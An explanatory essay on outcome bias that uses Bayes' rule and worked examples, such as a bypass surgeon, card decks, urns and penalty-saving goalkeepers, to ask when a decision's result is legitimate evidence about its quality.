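# Whether outcomes are legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision

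## Good decisions, good outcomes and what an evaluator can see

Chest pain from a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to give up work he enjoyed, and it keeps him from travelling. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have this operation die from it. His surgeon recommends it, and he dies during the operation. Anyone who now evaluates the surgeon's decision knows the outcome, which she did not know when she made it. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, an evaluator can justifiably conclude about her decision from that knowledge.

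The case is taken, with small changes, from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which studies how people judge the decisions of others. The standard answer in decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, is to ignore the outcome when judging the decision. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) defines a good decision as one that fits the preferences and knowledge of the decision maker. A good outcome is one that the decision maker finds desirable. Luck can give a good decision a bad outcome, or the reverse. The surgeon's recommendation may therefore have been good even though the patient died, and it was already good or bad before the operation began.

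The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called every real decision a bet, and one judges a bet by its stakes and odds. Without surgery, the man can expect about 10 more years, all of them in pain. With surgery, he has a 92% chance of about 15 years without the pain and an 8% chance of none, which averages 13.8 years (if the life expectancy of 70 is that of patients who survive the operation). He could still reasonably refuse if he dreads an early death more than he values the later years, because a sound decision depends on preferences as well as odds. His death does not change the odds or the life expectancies in this calculation.

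One reason for judging this way is fairness. In 1662 the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained that people censure an agent who acted as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances allowed. The other reason is practical. Information that arrives after a choice cannot improve that choice, so it has no place in the advice one would have given beforehand. Heckerman followed this principle when testing Pathfinder, a program that diagnoses lymph node diseases. He compared three methods of calculating a diagnosis by scoring them against the probabilities an expert gave for the same observations, without using the actual outcomes.

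He also says that good decisions matter because, short of knowing everything, making them consistently is the best way to get good outcomes in the long run. That remark can also support the opposite view. If good decisions lead to good outcomes more often than bad decisions do, an observer who can see only the outcome has still learned something about the decision.

### What "quality" can mean

Someone who asks about the quality of the surgeon's decision may be asking how sound this choice was, how carefully she informed herself, or how competent she is in general. In the strict sense, decision quality is soundness, meaning how good the choice was given the information and options she had when she made it.

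Now suppose she skipped a routine scan that would have put this patient's risk at 30%. Her recommendation was sound given the figure she had, and her mistake was not ordering the scan first. Some definitions count this mistake as part of the decision. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials, lists "factual competence" as one mark of a good decision and includes gathering information in it. By that standard the surgeon decided badly. The label matters little as long as an evaluator knows whether she failed to gather information or reasoned badly from what she had.

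A careful physician also skips tests that cannot change what she and her patient will do. In another case that Baron and Hershey wrote, a woman has a 5% chance of having a certain cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects the cancer in 80% of the women who have it and gives a false alarm in 20% of those who do not. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to about 17%, so the X-ray cannot change their decision.

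Competence is a trait of the person and becomes apparent over many decisions. An excellent surgeon can make an unsound recommendation at the end of a long shift, and a poor surgeon can arrive at the right recommendation for a foolish reason. In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants rated the decision and the physician's competence on separate scales. They were also told that someone else would carry out the procedure. In a pilot study without that assurance, people had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to count the outcome. This was reasonable, because a death during surgery may be strong evidence about a surgeon's technical skill but no evidence about her judgment.

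In ordinary speech, people don't separate these things, and they often include the result as well, since "a bad decision" can simply mean one that ended badly. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, urge researchers to separate an overall assessment of a decision from an assessment of how people made it. Their own survey about the choice of London to host the 2012 Games used a single scale that combined statements about the process (it was fair, it took all relevant information into account) with the statement that, overall, it was a good decision. But someone may agree with the overall statement because the Games went well, without being mistaken about the process.

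How much blame the surgeon deserves is a further question. Baron and Hershey think it is generally sensible to punish people more severely for more severe consequences, partly because an outsider can rarely find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence. They add that the rule might be worth keeping even where the outsider does know, because it could set clearer precedents for others. This second reason is about the effects of punishing, so a person could accept it and still hold that the surgeon's recommendation was sound.

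### Who knew what, and when

Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision by who has it and when. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only whoever evaluates the decision knows when judging it. Joint information is what the decision maker knew when deciding and the evaluator also knows when judging.

In the surgeon's case, the patient's age and the 8% figure are joint information, and the death is judge information. The actor information might include how frail the man looked on the ward, what he told her about his fear of the operation, a colleague's warning in the corridor, and reasons she never wrote down. Decision makers can also evaluate their own decisions later. If the surgeon reviews her own case after a year, she knows that the patient died, and anything she has forgotten has become actor information.

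Baron and Hershey set out to demonstrate an error, but they first concede that outcomes, though they play no direct part in evaluating a decision, "may play a very appropriate indirect role" by changing what the evaluator believes about the information the decision maker had. An evaluator who does not know what risk of death the surgeon foresaw may assume that it was higher if the patient died than if he lived. If the evaluator knows only the outcome, it is reasonable to suppose at first that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a badly made decision. Baron and Hershey expect outcomes to be most useful when the decision maker knew a great deal that the evaluator does not, and especially when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the evaluator about it.

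They do set one limit, which is that an evaluator can learn nothing about the decision maker's preferences from an outcome. This looks too strong. If a death makes it more likely that the surgeon accepted a high risk, it also makes it somewhat more likely that she was generally willing to accept high risks.

Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence for the next decision. Someone who draws a red card from a deck learns a little about the proportion of red cards in it, but only if they didn't already know that proportion. Similarly, a death bears on the advice for the next patient if the hospital is unsure of its own death rate. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) mainly distinguish between two uses of hindsight. They argue that knowledge gained from it serves people well when applied to present actions and future plans, but may lead them into error when applied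 to the past. Their example is a physician who has a recent X-ray showing an unmistakable tumour, and testifies that a colleague should have seen it in an earlier X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. The warning is fair in that case, where the court can examine the earlier X-ray. It is weaker when the decision maker acted on information the evaluator has never seen, because the outcome may be one of the few clues to that information.

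### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much an outcome should change an evaluator's belief that a decision was sound. The prior is the probability the evaluator gave to the decision being sound before learning the outcome, and the posterior is the probability after learning it. The evaluator gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the decision was sound divided by its probability if the decision was unsound.

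The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Write $S$ for "the decision was sound", $\bar{S}$ for "the decision was unsound" and $O$ for the outcome. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid O)}{P(\bar{S} \mid O)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\bar{S})} \times \frac{P(O \mid S)}{P(O \mid \bar{S})}$$

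or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the evaluator's belief where it was. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the decision was sound, and a ratio above 1 raises them.

The X-ray for cancer is a more familiar example of the rule. A 5% chance of cancer is odds of 1 to 19. A positive result is four times as probable with cancer as without it (80% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of 4 in 23 (about 17%). So even a positive X-ray could not raise the probability to the 20% at which the woman and her physician would act.

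To apply the rule to the surgeon, an evaluator needs to estimate how often patients die after sound recommendations of this kind and how often they die after unsound ones. It probably helps to estimate the two rates separately, since Heckerman reports that the pathologist who supplied the probabilities for Pathfinder found likelihood ratios much harder to state directly. If the evaluator knows that this patient's risk was 8% whatever the surgeon was thinking, both rates are 8%, the ratio is 1, and the death should not change the evaluator's view of the recommendation. If the evaluator does not know the patient's risk, the rates can differ, since surgeons who decide badly will presumably recommend surgery for more patients who should not have it.

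### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and resulting

Outcome bias means letting an outcome change a judgment of a decision's quality more than its value as evidence justifies. Someone who thinks a little less of the surgeon after the death is therefore not necessarily biased. Blank and colleagues also reserve the word "bias" for cases where people give the outcome undue weight. Baron and Hershey accept that they cannot prove a bias merely by showing that people take outcomes into account, so they gave participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew. They reasoned that participants then had no need to infer any of this information from the outcome, so any influence it had was a mistake.

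Hindsight bias, as Roese and Vohs define it, is the belief that an event was easier to predict than it seemed before it happened. They distinguish three levels, and a nurse on the surgeon's ward could show all of them. She may misremember her own forecast and think she said the man would die. She may also believe that his death was inevitable, or that she herself could have foreseen it. Hedden disputes that hindsight bias is always an error, arguing in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people who learn that an event happened are often right to conclude that the earlier evidence pointed to it more strongly than they had thought.

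Two reviewers of the surgeon's file could each show one of these biases. The first reads about the death and comes to feel that the risk must have been obvious, and nearer 30% than 8%. This is hindsight bias, and if he condemns the recommendation, he does so because he has the odds wrong. The second agrees that 8% was the right figure but marks the surgeon down anyway because the patient died. This is outcome bias without hindsight bias. According to Blank and colleagues, hindsight bias comes from knowing the outcome, whatever it was, while outcome bias depends on whether the outcome was good or bad. In practice, one reviewer can easily show both.

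Resulting, a term from poker, is the cruder habit of equating the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome. *Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018), by a former professional poker player, takes its main example from the 2015 Super Bowl. Pete Carroll, the coach of the Seattle Seahawks, called for a pass from the one-yard line in the last half-minute, and the other side intercepted it and won. Headlines called it the worst call in the game's history, although opponents had intercepted only about 2% of passes from that position over the previous fifteen seasons. *Innovating in Bets* (Duke, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2019), a later conversation, considers what would have happened if Carroll had ordered the run that everybody expected and it had failed. Duke suspects that the press would have praised the opposing defence and not criticised Carroll. If she is right, people judge decisions by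 their results more readily when the choice was unusual.

People also judge their own decisions by the outcomes. A chief executive told Duke that his worst decision of the year was firing his company's president, because sales had since fallen and two replacements had disappointed. Before firing him, the company had measured itself against its competitors, hired a coach for him and considered splitting his job. The executive added that he should have known how it would turn out, which is hindsight bias as well as resulting.

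In the surgeon's case, resulting means concluding from the patient's death that her recommendation was bad, without estimating the risk or forming a prior opinion of her judgment. In Bayes' rule, this amounts to setting the likelihood ratio of a death to zero, as if a sound recommendation could never end in death. At this level of risk, 8 in every 100 sound recommendations do.

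## Why a result is evidence about reasons the evaluator cannot see

In 1981 the psychologists Mitchell and Kalb gave nurses descriptions of cases such as one in which a nurse leaves a patient's bed rail down and the patient falls out. Some cases ended in harm and others did not, and knowing the ending changed how probable the harm seemed. Baron and Hershey allow that this effect may have been hindsight bias, but they also offer a more favourable explanation. The nurse at the bedside could see whether the patient was alert or had slept fitfully, and the nurses reading the description could not. A fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless, and therefore that the nurse ignored a warning.

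The general argument for learning from outcomes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sound decisions of this kind succeed more often than unsound ones.
2. The evaluator is unsure whether this decision was sound.
3. So a success should raise the evaluator's probability that the decision was sound, and a failure should lower it.

The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the decision was sound, $a$ the success rate of sound decisions and $b$ the success rate of unsound ones. The overall chance of success is $m = pa + (1-p)b$, an average of the two rates. If $a$ is greater than $b$, and $p$ is neither 0 nor 1, then $m$ lies between them. The two posteriors are

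$$P(S \mid \text{success}) = p \times \frac{a}{m} \qquad\qquad P(S \mid \text{failure}) = p \times \frac{1-a}{1-m}$$

Since $a$ is greater than $m$, the first fraction is above 1 and the second is below 1. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject one of the premises.

### One failure and one success

Suppose the evaluator's prior is 0.70, sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones succeed 50% of the time. Out of 100 such decisions, the evaluator should expect these numbers:

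| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Unsound | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Of the 29 failures, 14 followed sound decisions, so a failure lowers the probability that the decision was sound from 0.70 to about 0.48. Of the 71 successes, 56 followed sound decisions, so a success raises that probability from 0.70 to about 0.79. Sound decisions fail 20% of the time and unsound ones 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 for a failure. The corresponding success rates are 80% and 50%, which give a ratio of 1.6 for a success.

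The failure moves the evaluator by 22 points and the success by only 9, but successes are more common. If each posterior is weighted by how often its result occurs, the average is the prior:

$$0.71 \times \frac{56}{71} + 0.29 \times \frac{14}{29} = 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70$$

This is true for any numbers. Multiplying the posterior after a given result by the probability of that result gives the probability that the decision was sound and had that result. Adding these products over all possible results gives the prior probability that the decision was sound.

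An evaluator who marks people down for failure must therefore also mark them up for success. Suppose a manager's opinion of a decision falls from 0.70 to 0.48 after a failure but stays at 0.70 after a success, because she expected success. Before she hears the result, the opinion she should expect to hold afterward is, on average, about 0.64. If she can foresee that drop, she has no reason to wait for the result before lowering her opinion, so her 0.70 was too high.

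Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. This can be a sensible way to spend a limited budget. In the example, 15 of the 29 failures came from unsound decisions, compared with 15 of the 71 successes, so an inquiry into a failure is more likely to find an unsound decision. But half of the unsound decisions succeeded, and an organisation that investigates only failures will never examine those. If it also revises its opinion of its staff only after failures, it will gradually come to think too badly of them.

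### Whether sound decisions succeed more often

The first premise holds because information is usually some guide to what will happen, so people who act on what the evidence supports get what they want more often than people who ignore or misread it. The premise is not true by definition, because the definition of soundness doesn't include success.

A result is not evidence about the quality of someone's reasoning when nobody can have useful information about the outcome. A gambler who bets on red at a fair roulette wheel after long thought is as likely to win as one who bets on red because of a dream. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an evaluator can learn nothing from a win about how either of them reasoned. Sound reasoning can also make success less likely, because it may favour a small chance of a very large gain. If careless people would have chosen something safer, a failure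 can then count in the decision's favour.

The two success rates must also come from cases that look alike to the evaluator. An excellent surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre one because her colleagues send her the sickest people. Comparing the two surgeons' overall death rates would then make good judgment look dangerous. An evaluator who knows that a patient was very ill should compare how often very ill patients die after sound recommendations with how often they die after unsound ones.

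So an evaluator needs some reason to believe the premise for the particular kind of decision being judged. It seems safe for most decisions in medicine or engineering, where expertise makes a difference and the aim is clear. It is much less safe for a single investment in a start-up, where most sound bets fail and good and bad judges may have similar success rates.

### When the evaluator already knows the reasons

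The second premise says that the evaluator is unsure, and one can prove that the argument fails without it. Let $I$ stand for everything the decision maker knew and wanted when choosing, including the options, and let $C$ stand for the choice. Suppose that quality depends only on these, so that some rule takes $I$ and $C$ and gives the verdict "sound" or "unsound". An evaluator who knows $I$, $C$ and the rule can work out the verdict before hearing the outcome $O$. For this evaluator, the probability that the decision was sound is already 1 or 0. No later news that had any chance of arriving can change such a probability, so

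$$P(S \mid I, C, O) = P(S \mid I, C)$$

Once the evaluator knows the decision-maker's information and choice, the outcome adds no evidence about the quality of the decision.

Strictly, the likelihood ratio has no value here, because one of its two halves assumes something that the evaluator has ruled out. But suppose she has a slight doubt that has nothing to do with the outcome. She may, for instance, have ticked the wrong box when she recorded her verdict. The chance of the outcome still depends on what the decision maker knew and did, and on the state of the world, but not on which box was the right one. Therefore

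$$\frac{P(O \mid I, C, S)}{P(O \mid I, C, \bar{S})} = \frac{P(O \mid I, C)}{P(O \mid I, C)} = 1$$

The evaluator can still learn a great deal about other things from the outcome. If the bypass patient dies, the evaluator may learn that he had a weak artery that no examination had revealed. The surgeon didn't know about the artery, so it is not part of $I$ and cannot change the verdict on her recommendation.

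The proof has three conditions, and in ordinary life an evaluator rarely meets all of them. If the standard of quality includes how well the surgeon informed herself, the evaluator also needs to know what she could have found out. An evaluator who has only the patient's file lacks part of $I$. An evaluator who has all of $I$ may still be unsure how strongly it indicated danger, and the outcome can be evidence about that too, as Hedden argues.

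Baron and Hershey describe a choice between two decks of cards in which an evaluator can meet all three conditions. A student chooses a deck on behalf of himself and a classmate, then draws a card from it. A red card wins each of them $20, and a black card wins nothing. Both students have checked that the ordinary deck has 26 red cards and 26 black ones. They can't inspect the other deck, the mystery deck, and don't know what proportion of its cards are red.

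The classmate learns nothing from a red card drawn from the ordinary deck, because she already knew its composition. But if every proportion of red cards in the mystery deck seemed equally likely at first, drawing a red card from it raises the chance that the next one is red from one half to about two thirds. The student therefore has good reason to choose the mystery deck again after winning with it and to switch after losing.

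But even the mystery deck gives the classmate no evidence about the first choice. The student knew no more about that deck than she did, so she can learn something about the deck from the red card, but nothing about his reasons.

The result becomes evidence about the student's reasons if he may have peeked at the deck, because he may then have had a reason that his classmate cannot see. Suppose the mystery deck has either 39 red cards or 13, and the classmate thinks there is an even chance that he looked at it first and chose it because it was mostly red. If he peeked, the chance of a red card was 75%. If he did not, it was 50%, because the two compositions were equally likely. A red card therefore raises the probability that he peeked from 50% to 60%, and a black card lowers it to 33%.

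### From the result to what the decision maker knew

In real decisions, decision makers often have private information. In *Finding Error*, the law professor Sanchirico (2003) splits the inference from an outcome to that information into two steps. First, the evaluator infers the true risk from the outcome. An accident makes it more probable that the risk was high, just as a horse's win makes it more probable that the horse is fast. Second, the evaluator infers from the true risk what the decision maker believed about it, which requires that the decision maker was in a position to know about the risk. Sanchirico adds that the outcome is useful only if the decision maker is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything.

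He illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls each. One has 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other has 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws a ball and shows it only to the first of two groups. People in that group should be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red if the ball is red, and 25% confident if it is black. The second group knows that the first group saw a ball but not what colour it was, so it should be 50% confident that the urn is mostly red.

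The experimenter puts the ball back and draws another, which everyone sees, and it is red. The second group should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red. The chance that the first group's private ball was also red is then

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

After seeing the public draw, the second group should therefore put the probability that the first group already thought the urn was mostly red at 62.5%, up from 50%. This shift is smaller than the shift in what they should believe about the urn, because a single private ball was an imperfect guide to its contents. If the first group had looked inside the urn, the probability would be 75%. If the first group had seen no ball at all, the second group could infer nothing about their beliefs from the public draw. The better placed a decision maker was to know the risk, the more an evaluator can infer from the result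 about what the decision maker knew.

Sanchirico argues that because the outcome is evidence of the risk, and the risk is evidence of what the decision maker believed, the outcome is evidence of what the decision maker believed. But evidence is not always transitive in this way. The inference works for the urns because, once the experimenter has chosen an urn, the colour of the private ball has no effect on the colour of the public one. Outside the laboratory, people act on what they know, which can change the outcome. Sanchirico suggests that a microwave oven blowing up in a customer's home is evidence about how often such ovens blew up in the manufacturer's tests. But a manufacturer who had seen them blow up would probably have fixed the design before selling any. The explosion might then be better evidence that the manufacturer never tested the oven properly than that it knew of the danger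 and sold the oven anyway. Both would count against the manufacturer, but they are different mistakes.

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about risks or urns. He considers someone who has to judge how strongly another person's evidence supported a claim $H$, for example that a train would derail on a dangerous stretch of track. Let $X$ be the degree of support, from 0 to 1. He argues that a rational judge's expectation of $X$ should usually be higher after learning that $H$ is true:

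$$E[X \mid H] > E[X]$$

Hedden begins with a judge who knows nothing about the other person, the evidence or the claim. If evidence consists only of truths, it can never logically rule out something that happened. A judge who learns that $H$ is true can therefore conclude that the person's evidence did not rule it out. Hedden also assumes that evidence is not generally misleading, meaning that a body of evidence picked at random is more likely to support truths than falsehoods. He considers this much more plausible than assuming that the world is orderly or predictable, and warns that denying it leads towards general scepticism.

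In his exception, an evil demon has been planting misleading evidence, so learning that $H$ is true should make the judge less confident that the evidence supported it. Fraud is a more ordinary example. If a swindler showed his investors forged accounts, the collapse of his company is not evidence that those accounts pointed to a collapse.

Most evaluators know something about the evidence the decision-maker had. In the experiment from which Hedden adapts the railway case, mock jurors received expert testimony on the causes of derailments, an official declaration that the track was hazardous and the company's appeal against it. Hedden replies that a long-serving railway employee will also have seen many things that no short briefing can convey, and the derailment is still evidence about those things.

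With a stronger assumption, one can calculate the size of the effect. Suppose that the evidence is well calibrated, meaning that events which the evidence supports to degree 0.14 happen 14% of the time, and so on for every other degree. Then

$$E[X \mid H] = \frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]} = E[X] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{E[X]}$$

where the variance, $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, measures how much the strength of the evidence differs from case to case. If it never differs, the second term is zero and the outcome is uninformative.

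Suppose the evaluator of the bypass operation knows only the average death rate of 8%, while the surgeon can also see whether a patient looks frail or robust. Half of her patients look frail, and 14% of them die. The other half look robust, and 2% of them die. She operates on both groups, and the files do not record who looked frail. Out of 200 patients, 14 frail and 2 robust ones die, so seven of every eight deaths are among the frail. After a death, the evaluator should therefore raise the estimate of the risk that the surgeon could see from 8% to 12.5%. Many psychologists would call this revision hindsight bias, but here it is correct.

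Her decision may still have been good. At a 14% risk, the operation offers this patient an average of 12.9 more years (86% of 15), against 10 years in pain without it. It would add years on average until the risk reached one third. A death counts against the recommendation only to the extent that it raises the probability that the surgeon saw a risk too high for this patient to accept. Hedden's argument is about evidence, so an evaluator applying it to decisions also has to judge whether the risk was too high for the patient.

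### How people infer skill from a single result

At the 2006 World Cup, the quarter-final between Germany and Argentina went to penalties. Someone had given the German goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, a piece of paper saying where each Argentinian was likely to shoot, and the Argentinians did not know this. He saved two shots. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, use his case to introduce a mathematical model of how people credit or blame someone for a result. One part of the model is an inference about the person, made by Bayes' rule. (The other part concerns whether the person's action made a difference to the result.)

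The model has three types of goalkeeper. An average one knows the striker's habits and usually dives to the likelier side. A skilled one can also tell where this particular shot is going. An unskilled one thinks he can tell but is mistaken, so he tends to dive the wrong way. All three sometimes depart from their usual choice. An observer starts with a prior for each type, sees the dive and the result, and multiplies each prior by the probability that such a goalkeeper would have dived that way.

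Suppose a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time, and the goalkeeper dives left and misses the ball. Under the model's settings, an unskilled goalkeeper would make this dive about 82% of the time, an average one 29% and a skilled one 18%. The prior probabilities of the three types are 26%, 43% and 31%. After the miss, the model's probabilities are 54% that he is unskilled, 32% that he is average and 15% that he is skilled (rounded). Participants' own estimates averaged 61%, 24% and 15%, which lowers the share of future shots he would be expected to save from about 55% to about 38%. When he dived left and saved the shot, participants put the probability that he was skilled at 68%, apparently reasoning that he had seen something in the striker's run-up that they had not.

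Gerstenberg and colleagues compared the goalkeepers with game-show contestants, who bet on where a two-coloured spinner would stop and had no equivalent of a kicker's run-up to read. In the first experiment, 83 participants gave goalkeepers more credit for a success when they had chosen the unlikely side, but gave contestants less credit for a success when they had bet on the unlikely colour. Presumably participants thought that the goalkeeper, unlike the contestant, might have had a hidden reason for the choice.

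Participants in the second experiment were told that some contestants really could foresee where the spinner would stop. Of the 41 people who judged contestants, 27 mostly took a win on the unlikely colour as a sign of skill and gave it more credit than a win on the likely colour. The other 14 thought the winner was as likely to be unskilled as skilled, and gave the unlikely win less credit. The two groups saw the same results but disagreed about whether the first premise of the Bayesian argument, that good judgment makes success more likely, held in such a game.

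These experiments support the claim that people treat results as evidence about a person roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They are weaker evidence that people give results the right weight. Instead of asking participants for their priors, the researchers inferred them from the judgments participants made after seeing the results, so someone with unreasonable priors could fit the model just as well.

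A third experiment included results that should have had almost no weight. A gardener chooses between a fertiliser that works 30% of the time and one that works 70% of the time. He picks the weaker one and the flower fails to grow, but participants also learn that it would have failed with the other one. Skilled gardeners in this experiment can sense whether a fertiliser will work on a particular flower, and bad ones sense it wrongly. If neither fertiliser would have worked, sensing this gives a gardener no reason to prefer one to the other, so the failure cannot help an observer to tell a skilled gardener from a bad one. The model's probabilities were 37% that he was skilled and 33% that he was bad. The 41 participants' average answers were 21% and 54%. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed that skilled gardeners can make flowers grow with any fertiliser.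 If so, their conclusion about his gardening was reasonable, but it was not evidence about his choice of fertiliser.

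## How far one result should move a judgment, and when that becomes resulting

How far one result should move a judgment depends on how much the success rates of sound and unsound decisions differ. In the earlier example, where sound decisions succeeded 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%, a failure lowered the evaluator's probability that the decision was sound from 70% to 48%. If the rates were 52% and 50%, the same failure would lower it only to 69%. The table gives these two cases and a third, all starting from a prior of 70%.

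| Success rate if sound | Success rate if unsound | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Posterior after a failure | Posterior after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 48% | 79% |
| 52% | 50% | 0.96 | 69% | 71% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.10 | 19% | 72% |

If sound decisions succeed 99% of the time and unsound ones 90%, failure is uncommon after either but ten times as common after an unsound one. A single failure is then strong evidence that the decision was unsound, while a single success is almost no evidence that it was sound. Decisions about whether an aircraft is fit to fly may be like this. If so, it would be reasonable to suspect a mistake after one crash, but not to relax after one safe landing.

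There is also a limit to how much one failure should lower confidence that a decision was sound. Unsound decisions fail at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is never lower than the rate at which sound decisions fail. If sound decisions fail 20% of the time, the ratio is at least 0.2, and a single failure can't justify lowering the probability that the decision was sound from 70% to less than about 32%.

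### How many results it takes

If results are independent, the evaluator multiplies the odds that someone decides soundly by the likelihood ratio of each result. If sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%, a success multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a failure by 0.4. Someone who decides soundly will typically have four successes and one failure in five attempts, which multiplies the odds by $1.6^4 \times 0.4$, or about 2.6.

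It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the success rates of sound and unsound decisions. If the person's decisions are in fact sound, each result changes the logarithm of the odds, on average, by

$$D = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For rates of 80% and 50%, $D$ is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4$, or about 0.193. Suppose the evaluator wants the odds to shift twentyfold, which would take her from even odds to 95% confidence. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, she should expect to need about $3.0 / 0.193$, or roughly 16, results.

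That number is an average, and individual records vary a good deal. About 60% of sound decision makers will have at least 13 successes in 16 attempts, which multiplies the odds that they are sound by 29 or more. About 8% will have 10 or fewer, and an evaluator who applies the rule correctly will think worse of them than she did before seeing any results.

For rates of 52% and 50%, $D$ is only about 0.0008, and the same shift takes about 3,700 results. Someone who made one such decision every working day would need about 15 years to produce them. The number of results needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the rates, so halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number. This explains why experienced players advised Duke, when she took up poker, not to change her strategy just because a few hands had gone badly. Duke has since described outcomes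 and decision quality as "relatively loosely correlated", which is true of poker, at least over an evening.

A single decision has only one result. The other 15, or 3,699, have to come from decisions the person made in the same way, so they are direct evidence about whether that way of deciding is sound. The results also have to be independent. If a bank officer approves 16 loans and a recession ruins all the borrowers, the evaluator learns little more from the 16 defaults than from one.

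### When a failure counts in favour of a decision

Suppose someone can choose between a 20% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of $100. The first option is worth $200 on average and the second $90, so the first is better for anyone who can afford the risk. An evaluator initially thinks the person was equally likely to choose either option, then learns only that the choice paid nothing. This happens 80% of the time with the better option and 10% of the time with the worse one. The likelihood ratio is 8, so she should now be 89% confident that the person chose the better option. If she had learned only that the choice paid, her confidence should have fallen to 18%.

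Even if the evaluator knew the exact prize, a better result would not always indicate a better decision. A $1,000 prize would prove that the person chose well and a $100 prize that they chose badly, so the evaluator should think better of someone who won nothing than of someone who won $100.

The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when a better result is always better news. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quality, such as effort or ability, and let $f(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability of result $x$ at that quality. He calls $x$ "more favorable" than $y$ if it leaves the evaluator more optimistic than $y$ would, whatever her prior, unless she was already certain. More optimistic means that the probability that quality exceeds a given level is never lower after $x$ than after $y$, and is higher for at least one level. He proves that $x$ is more favourable exactly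 when, for every higher quality $\theta_H$ and lower quality $\theta_L$,

$$\frac{f(x \mid \theta_H)}{f(x \mid \theta_L)} > \frac{f(y \mid \theta_H)}{f(y \mid \theta_L)}$$

For a decision that is either sound or unsound, results have the strict monotone likelihood ratio property if the likelihood ratio rises with every improvement in the result. If the only possible results are success and failure, the property is the premise that sound decisions succeed more often than unsound ones. In the choice of gambles, the ratio is 8 for winning nothing, zero for winning $100 and infinite for winning $1,000, so the property fails.

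In Milgrom's own example of a failure, a worker's profits are the sum of effort and luck. Effort ranges from 0 to 0.9, and luck is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. A profit of 0.9 can come only from the greatest possible effort and bad luck, while a profit of 1.0 can come only from no effort and good luck. An employer who knows this should think less of the worker after the higher profit.

In many standard models, including the bell curve, a better result is always stronger evidence of a better decision, provided that better decisions raise the average result and leave the spread unchanged. This can fail when worse decision makers also take bigger risks. Suppose a careful fund manager earns 6% a year on average with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points, and a reckless one earns 2% with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow bell curves, a return of 6% has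 a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the careful manager. The ratio is about 0.13 for a loss of 20% and about 0.26 for a gain of 30%, so both results favour the reckless manager. An investor therefore has reason to suspect recklessness after a very large gain as well as after a very large loss.

The earlier example of the surgeon with the sickest patients is more troubling. Suppose two surgeons operate equally well, but one is a better judge of who should have surgery. Half of the patients she operates on are very ill, and 20% of them die, compared with 4% of the others, so her overall death rate is 12%. The other surgeon turns away most very ill people, including many who would have benefited. Very ill patients make up only a tenth of his operations, but he chooses them badly and 30% of them die, compared with 6% of his other patients. His overall death rate is 8.4%.

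An evaluator who knows only that a patient died should conclude that the better judge of the two surgeons was more likely to have operated, by a factor of about 1.4. If the evaluator also knows how ill the patient was, the death is evidence that the weaker judge operated. For both kinds of patient, the better judge's death rate is two thirds of the weaker judge's, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.67. A hospital that compared only overall death rates would reward the weaker judge and give both surgeons a reason to refuse very ill patients.

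### Results with outside causes

A result is weaker evidence about a decision if something else could have caused it. In the earlier example, sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 50%. If an unforeseeable event, such as a freak storm, ruins the project 30% of the time whatever the manager decided, sound decisions fail 44% of the time and unsound ones 65%. The likelihood ratio of a failure then rises from 0.40 to about 0.68, and a failure lowers the evaluator's probability that the decision was sound from 70% to 61%, instead of to 48%.

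Successes are just as informative as before. Sound decisions now succeed 56% of the time and unsound ones 35%, but the ratio is still 1.6 because the storm never produces a success. If the outside event produced only successes, successes would be weaker evidence, while failures would be just as informative as before.

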